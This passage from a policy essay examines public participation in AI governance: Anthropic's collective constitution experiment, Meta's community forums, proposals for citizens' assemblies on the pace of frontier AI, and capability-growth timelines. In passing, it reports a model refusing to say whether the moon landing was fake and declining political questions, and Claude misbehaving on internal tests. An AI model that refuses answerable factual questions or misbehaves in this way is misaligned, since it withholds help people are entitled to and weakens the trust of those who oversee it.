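Moderators removed duplicates and nonsense, but also statements that couldn't be implemented through training or weren't about the chatbot's values. One of these would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. Because of these removals, participants could influence how the chatbot talked but not who should have access to it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with such choices.

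Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The organisers then scored each statement *s* by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

score(*s*) = *P*(agree | group A) × *P*(agree | group B)

The researchers ranked the statements by score and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement that 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed with would fail, because its score would be 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, even though about 83% of all participants would support it.

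*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a step towards more democratic AI but also as a kind of majority rule. The formula was much harder to satisfy than a majority vote. Democracy Technologies reports that 56% of participants wanted the AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and only 25% disagreed, yet the statement did not make the final list. But the formula protects a minority only if it is large enough for Polis to identify as a group. People with an unusual view who are scattered across both groups can easily be outvoted.

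Choosing statements this way also favours those that hardly anyone would oppose. Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how little voters disagreed, and suggested that public participation might overcome partisan differences. But people can easily agree that a chatbot should be respectful and truthful. They are more likely to disagree when a truthful answer would offend someone, and the organisers left such conflicts for the model to resolve.

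Finally, the organisers turned each statement into an instruction. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

### A model trained on the public's principles

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. There is no baseline for judging this overlap, as with the overlap between the citizens' research topics and the expert reports in CIMULACT. Two groups of Anthropic employees writing separately might also have shared only half their ideas.

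Anthropic then trained two models, one with the public's constitution and one with the company's own, using the same data, settings and number of training steps. In almost all other exercises of this kind, researchers have had to guess what would have happened without public input. Here they could compare the first model's answers with those of the model Anthropic would have built anyway.

The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, especially disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness. The gap was 22 Elo points, which means raters would prefer the standard model in about 53% of direct comparisons.

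The models also handled controversial questions differently. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained at length why the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the public's model declined to give an opinion on political survey questions more often than the standard model did. Huang and colleagues think the public's model's emphasis on objectivity explains both results.

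This is strong evidence that the public's constitution changed how a model behaved, but weaker evidence that the public's values did. The two constitutions also differed in wording and repetition, and a list of things to do might produce different behaviour from a list of things to avoid, whoever wrote it. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. The experiment's design could also have hidden an effect. Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts, which it later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts.

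The experiment also showed how much such exercises depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic says the team might not have managed the training without working closely with the method's original developers. An outside group with a good public constitution could not have applied it to Claude on its own.

### What reached the released Claude models

The public could not use the experimental model, and Anthropic had agreed only to build a small version for research. But Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) states that the company gave its product Claude one principle from the public exercise, which tells it to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of Claude's other principles were the same as those Anthropic published in May 2023, before the exercise.

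By the usual count this is very low uptake, because the public had proposed several dozen ideas that Anthropic's constitution lacked. But the evidence of influence is better than it is for many of the high uptake rates that governments report. Anthropic's earlier list provides a dated draft for comparison, the company names the exercise as the source, and the experiment had shown the benefit of the public's approach. Staff might eventually have added something similar on their own, but nothing indicates that they had planned to.

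The principle was also easy to accept because it improved the model's scores on a bias test and few customers would object to it. Anthropic did not report adding any of the public's principles on objectivity, which were among the biggest differences between the two constitutions.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document explaining the character and values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic employees led the writing, and the other contributors include several Claude models. When Anthropic announced the document, it said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and did not mention a public vote. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary from the California Law Review, calls the constitution the most sophisticated document on AI governance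 that any company has published.

Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long, connected argument because it thinks a model that understands the reasons behind its values will cope better with new situations than one that follows a list. The change probably made public input harder to use. A sentence that won a vote could go into the list almost unaltered, but now an author has to decide what each sentence contributes to the argument. The public could still vote on particular dilemmas or comment on drafts, but someone at the company would have to work the results into the text.

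Anthropic has since consulted scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. According to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, one discussion about the role of mentors led staff to give Claude a tool that reminds it of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude misbehaved less on several internal tests when it had the tool, though the company is still working out whether the reminder or the pause to use the tool made the difference. This is a clear link between a conversation and a technical experiment, but the participants had relevant expertise, so it is weak evidence for consulting a cross-section of the public.

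### Meta's Community Forums and the forum on AI agents

Meta has held larger exercises that included discussion among participants. Its first Community Forum, in 2022, brought together more than 6,000 people in 32 countries to consider how to deal with bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Meta's partner was Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Two later forums dealt with AI chatbots and AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, reports that 1,500 people from six countries took part in these two forums. They received briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts.

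The main result of a deliberative poll is usually a change in the participants' opinions. Siu, the lab's associate director, writes that deliberation leaves people better informed and better able to weigh competing aims. She also reports that participants were open to various uses of chatbots as long as people were properly informed. Neither finding shows that Meta changed a policy, and Siu does not name one it changed.

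Meta could benefit from the forums even if its rules stayed the same. If participants become more comfortable with chatbots after learning about them, the company gets encouraging market research and perhaps a way to reassure regulators. The condition that people be properly informed is also fairly easy to meet, for example with an on-screen notice. The EU's AI Act separately requires companies to tell people in many situations that they are dealing with an AI system, so such a notice would not prove that Meta had listened to the forums.

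Siu wrote her article after journalists had revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages once the journalists asked about them, which is a much clearer case of outside influence on a company's rules than anything Siu reports from the forums. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the rule was indefensible once people knew about it, while the forums covered questions on which reasonable people differ. Still, two public forums on chatbots had not shown the public the rules Meta's chatbots followed.

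Stanford then announced an industry-wide forum on AI agents for the autumn of 2025, with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. According to Siu, it was meant to show companies what users want, help them win users' trust, and support common standards over the longer term. Including several companies could make costly advice easier to accept. A firm that requires its agent to ask before every purchase may lose customers to a rival whose agent doesn't, and a shared standard would remove that disadvantage. Including several companies could also make advice easier to ignore, because each can wait for the others to act first. Siu's description of the plan doesn't mention any of the six promising to adopt the recommendations or to explain why it rejected them.

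### Legitimacy and the case for regulation

Critics suspect that companies run these exercises to gain legitimacy, and the companies partly agree. OpenAI says a key goal of its 2025 study is to increase the legitimacy of its decisions, and it worries that a heavily automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. Huang and colleagues write that they took seriously the responsibility that comes with invoking "democratic legitimacy or public will" to justify a model's principles.

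The documented changes are a better guide than stated motives, and the companies have given up little in making those changes. OpenAI clarified a rule on political writing, and Anthropic added a principle that improved its results on a bias test. Both changes fit Gregory and Thorpe's economic account of public engagement. A request to give up a profitable feature or delay a release would have tested that account, but neither exercise gave participants much opportunity to make one.

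Companies and their partners reply that public input complements regulation. When OpenAI launched its grants, it argued that AI systems need more detailed and adaptable guidance than the law provides, such as when a chatbot should criticise a public figure. That seems right, and many people would not want a government to decide that question. Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project told Democracy Technologies that her group began with companies because they were already making consequential decisions. She hopes public input will eventually become mandatory or part of fixed standards. Her group took no money from OpenAI or Anthropic and kept editorial control of the consultations, so they are harder to dismiss as paid publicity.

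The argument is weaker for decisions with larger consequences. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover how a company is run, and that it could do harm by distracting people from such questions. Siu, whose lab organises forums for the industry, says that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create frameworks that encourage public deliberation. The Americans who ranked safety priorities for OpenAI in 2023 put regulation near the top, so a company that treated their participation as a reason for less regulation would be going against their advice.

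Speed is the strongest practical argument for consulting the public through companies. Anthropic released Claude 3 with the disability principle about five months after publishing the experiment, and OpenAI planned to include its edits in the next version of the Spec. But legislatures can also act quickly. Taiwan passed its law on fraudulent advertising within four months of the citizens' deliberation. A law is also more durable, because platforms in Taiwan must verify advertisers until the legislature votes to change the rule, whereas Anthropic could replace the constitution containing the public's one principle whenever it chose.

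Companies can also reject advice without anyone noticing. OpenAI deserves some credit for naming two popular proposals that it did not adopt and giving reasons, which the Spanish councils usually failed to do. But it did so voluntarily, and its internal reviews are private. Unlike a minister, a company does not answer to voters. It can decline to publish survey results it dislikes, and users may never learn that the survey took place.

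## Proposals for a public say over the goals and pace of AI

None of these company exercises asked the public whether developers should build more powerful models, or how quickly. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would put such questions to citizens. They differ in who would receive the answer, whether the recipient would have to respond, whether the decision would still be open and whether the public could say no.

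### A global assembly and the stag hunt

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made the case for a global assembly on AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, when Audrey Tang was Taiwan's digital minister. In September 2026, Tang and Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, applied the idea to the speed of development in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026). They argue that an assembly could help to slow the most advanced, or "frontier", AI if it represented humanity's diversity and was independent of governments and AI companies.

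Eleven days earlier Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang think these statements won't stop the race between the companies, because it is part of another race between the United States and China. Each government fears that restraint would give the other an advantage, and American companies and officials cite China as a reason to avoid binding rules at home.

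They compare both races to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. Everyone would rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only after coming to doubt that the others will stay. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare stands for the lead that one company or country gains by racing on.

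Some invented numbers show how much trust this takes. Let a shared slowdown be worth 4 to each company, racing be worth 3, and slowing down while somebody else races be worth nothing. A company that puts the probability of all its rivals slowing down at *p* should join them if

4*p* > 3, that is, *p* > 0.75

With one rival, the company needs to be 75% confident. With five rivals who decide independently, it needs to be about 94% confident in each, because 0.944⁵ ≈ 0.75. A reliable witness could raise that confidence even if it couldn't force companies to comply.

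The argument fails if a company would gain more by racing alone than by joining the slowdown. If racing alone were worth 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a company that learned everyone else had slowed would still do better by racing. In American politics, the argument that China wins if America slows down reflects a fear of being the only one to stop, which a trusted witness could ease. But *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". This suggests that he values the lead itself. If so, someone would first have to persuade him that winning is dangerous too.

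Landemore and Tang write that reassurance requires verification and a witness credible to all sides. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival company, let alone a rival government, has little reason to rely on their findings. Randomly selected citizens from many countries would be harder to suspect of working for one side.

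The assembly's members could not inspect a training run themselves, so rivals would have to trust its technical inspectors as well as its members. The assembly might be most useful if it chose the inspectors, told them what to look for and published what they found. It would need the same access to Chinese companies as to American ones.

The assembly's independence makes it more believable but leaves nobody with a duty to act on its findings, much as with the 1997 panel near Boston and the People's Panel that followed the Bletchley Park summit from outside. Washington and Beijing could fix this by accepting the assembly as a witness before either knew what it would report. They would have good reason to do so if they already wanted a shared slowdown and lacked only trust.

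If they didn't, the pressure would have to come from public opinion, and it would be uneven. In the Flemish experiment, ignoring a panel lowered trust in the government by about a quarter of a point, which is very little compared with a strategic lead. China's leaders don't face competitive national elections. An American official could reasonably worry that the assembly would restrain only one side.

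### A consultation through chatbots

A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposed a faster approach that would use the most popular chatbots to ask people everywhere what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month.

The plan has three tiers. AI models would turn the answers into a draft statement of principles within months and identify where regions disagree. People would then discuss and correct the draft in online meetings. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their results to a global assembly that could amend or replace the draft. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene that assembly so that the companies that started the process don't control it.

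The first tier looks feasible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But this is a poor way to find out whether the public wants to say no to AI, because it would miss people who avoid chatbots, who are probably the most likely to want less AI. The models could also distort the answers. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that found that leading models often express more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries. Similarly, Canada's AI-assisted summary underrepresented sceptics.

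Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected, and she relies on the slower tiers for similar corrections. But those tiers cost much more, and companies may see little reason to pay for them once they have a draft that appears to have public backing.

The final document would not be binding. Landemore hopes it would gain influence over decades, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as governments and campaigners cited it. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to preferential supplies of AI chips. This threat could work on a middle-sized country but is weak against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips and build many of the leading models.

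Landemore's experience is a reason not to depend on AI companies' goodwill. She advised OpenAI's grant programme in 2023 and writes that it never came close to what the company's reach could support.

### A place on the United Nations' programme

The Citizens' Track, the campaign for a permanent public role in UN talks on AI, is more specific about who should receive the public's advice. According to the University of Sheffield, the campaign's white paper combines community assemblies with engagement in global talks and connects them through "docking points", which are formal openings for public advice. Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives two examples: contributions to the agenda before a meeting, and slots on the main programme. The campaign hopes to create such openings at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, and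 at the AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

Campaigners still have time to get these proposals adopted. In November, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) described the Dialogue's new co-chairs as still shaping the roadmap for the second meeting. The Swiss foreign ministry has helped hold a workshop on the idea, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026).

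A slot on the programme would get public advice heard, but the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and can't slow anyone's work. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that governments and companies disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. There may therefore be no joint decision for the public to change. Davies wants communities to be able to choose whether to use AI at all, so people might be able to refuse it in their own schools or workplaces, but not to stop the development of a new model.

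Davies also asks for a standing mechanism to track how public advice shaped the discussions and to tell participants about it. This record would help evaluators, particularly if it included what governments had intended beforehand. It would not oblige a government to explain why it rejected advice.

The campaign promises more than past cases support. Davies writes that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock", but the best-documented cases each involve a single government, agency or company, and even in those cases participation usually had little influence. The campaign's main model for a global panel is a climate assembly of 100 people linked to COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil. Its members spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject and then made recommendations. The assembly is good evidence that such a panel can meet, but Davies names no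 government decision that it changed.

A much smaller example is more persuasive. In 2025 the British education ministry commissioned a dialogue on generative AI in schools. Teachers ran classroom discussions from a toolkit, and more than 1,000 students took part within six weeks. Davies reports that their views, which stressed the relationship between students and teachers, led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. Davies's organisation worked on the project, so dated drafts of the standards would be better evidence than this account. Still, unlike the UN Dialogue, the ministry had a specific document to revise and the power to revise it.

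### How much power passes to the public

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for comparing proposals to give the public a say over AI. The scale borrows from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, in which control passes step by step from the driver to the car. Here, control passes from a company or government that decides alone to a democratic process.

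| Level | What the democratic process does | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A company writes its rules alone |
| 1 | Informs a decision that the authority takes as it likes | OpenAI's 2025 study of its Model Spec |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance | Macron's promise to the climate convention, in part |
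| 3 | Takes a binding decision, if it is feasible | Ballots in Afghan villages |
| 4 | Takes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition occurs | None |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes | None |

Nearly all the exercises on AI are at level 1. Moving to level 2 would matter because a company could no longer defeat a proposal by doing nothing. Level 3 removes the veto, but someone still has to judge which proposals are feasible. OpenAI deferred a popular proposal on erotica because its safeguards needed more work, and a company could give the same reason for deferring almost any rule it disliked.

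The Afghan experiment comes closest to testing a move from level 1 to level 3. Binding ballots weakened local elites there but did not clearly strengthen ordinary men.

A high level of participation doesn't guarantee that the public can say no, because the scope of the question matters as much as the level. A company might let citizens write binding rules on how its chatbot discusses politics, but not let them decide whether it should train a stronger one.

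An organisation can also use different levels for different decisions. In one of Ovadya and colleagues' examples, a company puts the release of new models at level 2 and the rules for training them at level 4. A binding decision could expire after two years, or once a model passed a certain test. They warn against binding anyone to a badly made decision. So they would first check whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can resist manipulation, and whether the company can legally commit itself.

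The framework explains how a company could hand over power more clearly than why it would. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes would harm a company less than having to comply with later regulation, being broken up or losing public trust. A company that agreed would probably start with decisions that bring it more trouble than profit, such as how a chatbot should handle sensitive cultural subjects. It would have much less reason to give up control over when to train its next model.

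### Twelve months of deliberation

Even a company or government that wanted to listen might find the advice out of date when it arrived. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. During a process that lasts *t* months, this length grows by a factor of

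2^(*t* ÷ 3.6)

The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. On the current trend, that length doubles about 3.3 times a year, which is roughly a tenfold increase. If the trend continued, the best models would manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by the time a year-long assembly reported.

| Process | Months | Growth in task length | Growth if doubling took twice as long |
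|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian panel on AI | 2 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Taiwan's deliberation on fraud, up to the new law | 4 | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| French climate convention | 8.5 | 5.1 times | 2.3 times |
| Average citizens' assembly | 11 | 8.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Year-long assembly | 12 | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| Two-year process | 24 | 102 times | 10 times |

METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and a model that handles a task ten times as long isn't ten times as useful or dangerous. But briefing material could easily be out of date by the time participants vote. A panel briefed in March 2025 would have heard about models that could manage tasks of roughly an hour. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* adds that if governance lags years behind deployment, default practices will have shaped the norms before public debate catches up.

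The public's bargaining position may also weaken. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay advocating government by randomly selected citizens, discusses the worry that powerful people will lose their incentive to invest in others once AI can do the work. If that is right, an imperfect process that secures a binding commitment soon may be worth more than a better one in five years.

A standing panel is one answer to the timing problem, because its members are already recruited and trained when a question comes up. If it could meet for three weekends within six weeks, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by only about a third in that time. Toronto kept a panel on city planning for two years, and Paris has a permanent citizens' assembly. Claudia Chwalisz's essay in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* discusses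 the Paris assembly's collaborative drafting. Such drafting might shorten the step from a recommendation to a usable rule.

Lobbyists would find it easier to build relationships with a standing panel than with a temporary one, so its members would have to rotate. A standing panel also can't make the institution it advises work faster. Its advice could still arrive after officials had done much of the drafting, as CIMULACT's topics did.

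Organisers can also ask questions that should stay relevant for longer, such as how much risk of disaster people would accept in return for faster medical research. A question about whether a particular model is safe to release may be pointless by the time an assembly answers it. An assembly could turn its answer into a threshold, such as a ban on releasing any model until outside inspectors confirm that it can't help an amateur make a dangerous virus. That would be less vague than much early advice. But METR also found that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so a threshold could still be in force after the test it depends on has stopped working.

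A slowdown would also help. If doubling took twice as long, the rise during a year-long assembly would be threefold instead of tenfold, and a full pause would remove the problem while it lasted. But an assembly on whether to pause would need the pause before it reached a verdict, so somebody else would have to impose it. By Landemore and Tang's count, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed a call for Washington to back an international slowdown. According to the wording Tang quotes in SayIt's *2026-07-31 Civic Wave* (2026), they are asking for the "technical and governance tools" to pace AI, not for an immediate pause. Citizens could work out when to use such tools while engineers and diplomats develop them.

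### Competition with China

The US administration rejected an AI slowdown despite ample evidence that the public wanted one. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

A general poll question about the speed of AI development doesn't cover what people would want if China carried on. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls give only broad indicators of how the public may judge different proposals. An assembly could discuss specific conditions, and might recommend that the United States slow down only if inspectors confirmed that China had done so too. A president would find that recommendation harder to dismiss as helping China. But it would still be a more detailed version of a public preference that the government has already overridden. British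 ministers knew the public's view after GM Nation? and still set policy largely on other grounds.

Tang (2026), in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, replies that most AI need not slow down. Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, which range from bicycles to rockets, and argues that uses known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating. Tang would give them the computing power that would otherwise go into systems that no one understands. This lowers the economic cost of restraint, but it does less for a government that wants to stay ahead in military or scientific power, because the systems Tang would hold back are the ones such governments are competing to build.

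### What lay people can judge

Because some decisions about frontier AI are very technical, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes giving assemblies only part of the work. They would judge values and acceptable risk beforehand, and review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical failures, because this takes speed and expert knowledge and can involve information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would choose the response within limits an assembly had set in advance.

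This is a sensible division, but the people who set limits still need some technical understanding. They have to know roughly what society would give up under those limits, and they need an estimate of the risk, which AI experts disagree about enormously. An assembly might agree to accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and then learn that half its experts think the current chance is far higher and the other half think it is zero.

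Snohomish County's assembly is mildly encouraging, since its members approved their recommendations on AI with what New America calls "strong consensus". However, a county's use of AI is much closer to ordinary experience than training a frontier model, and people can agree on a bad idea. Organisers could learn more by giving the same question to two assemblies with different experts. If the two set similar limits, that would suggest the result depended less on who briefed them. Participants in NASA's forums in Boston and Phoenix heard about the same two options, but their results still differed by 29 percentage points.

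### Who runs the assembly

An assembly's organisers choose the experts and write the briefing material. The São Tomé experiment found that discussion leaders alone can have a large effect on a meeting's conclusions. If an assembly could slow frontier AI, some of the world's richest companies and most powerful governments would have a strong motive to influence those choices.

The people behind the current proposals also have ties to AI companies. Landemore advised OpenAI, Tang is a fellow of the Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on its public constitution, and two of Ovadya's co-authors worked at Meta. These ties give them useful knowledge and don't make the proposals insincere. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* rejects the idea that the enthusiasm for deliberation is just for show, because many people in the field deeply believe in deliberation.

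*AI and Democratic Publics*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the same writer and a colleague, makes a different criticism, that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation and should study enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A mini-public usually disbands after it reports, so there may be nobody left to protest when an authority drops its advice. Events at Meta fit this criticism, since questions from journalists led the company to change its chatbot rules, while its own forums have led to no documented change.

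Random selection stops a company from filling the room with its allies, but the company can still influence the agenda. To limit that influence, organisers could let both critics and supporters approve the briefing material, and take money only from a fund that no single donor controls. They could also divide participants into many groups with different facilitators. Taiwan's deliberation on fraud had 447 participants in 44 online rooms, according to Tang (2026), so one persuasive facilitator could have affected only about ten people.

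Unions, consumer groups and campaigners could then keep pressing for the recommendations after the assembly ended. They would probably press hardest for those they already supported, so a researcher would again struggle to tell what difference the assembly had made.
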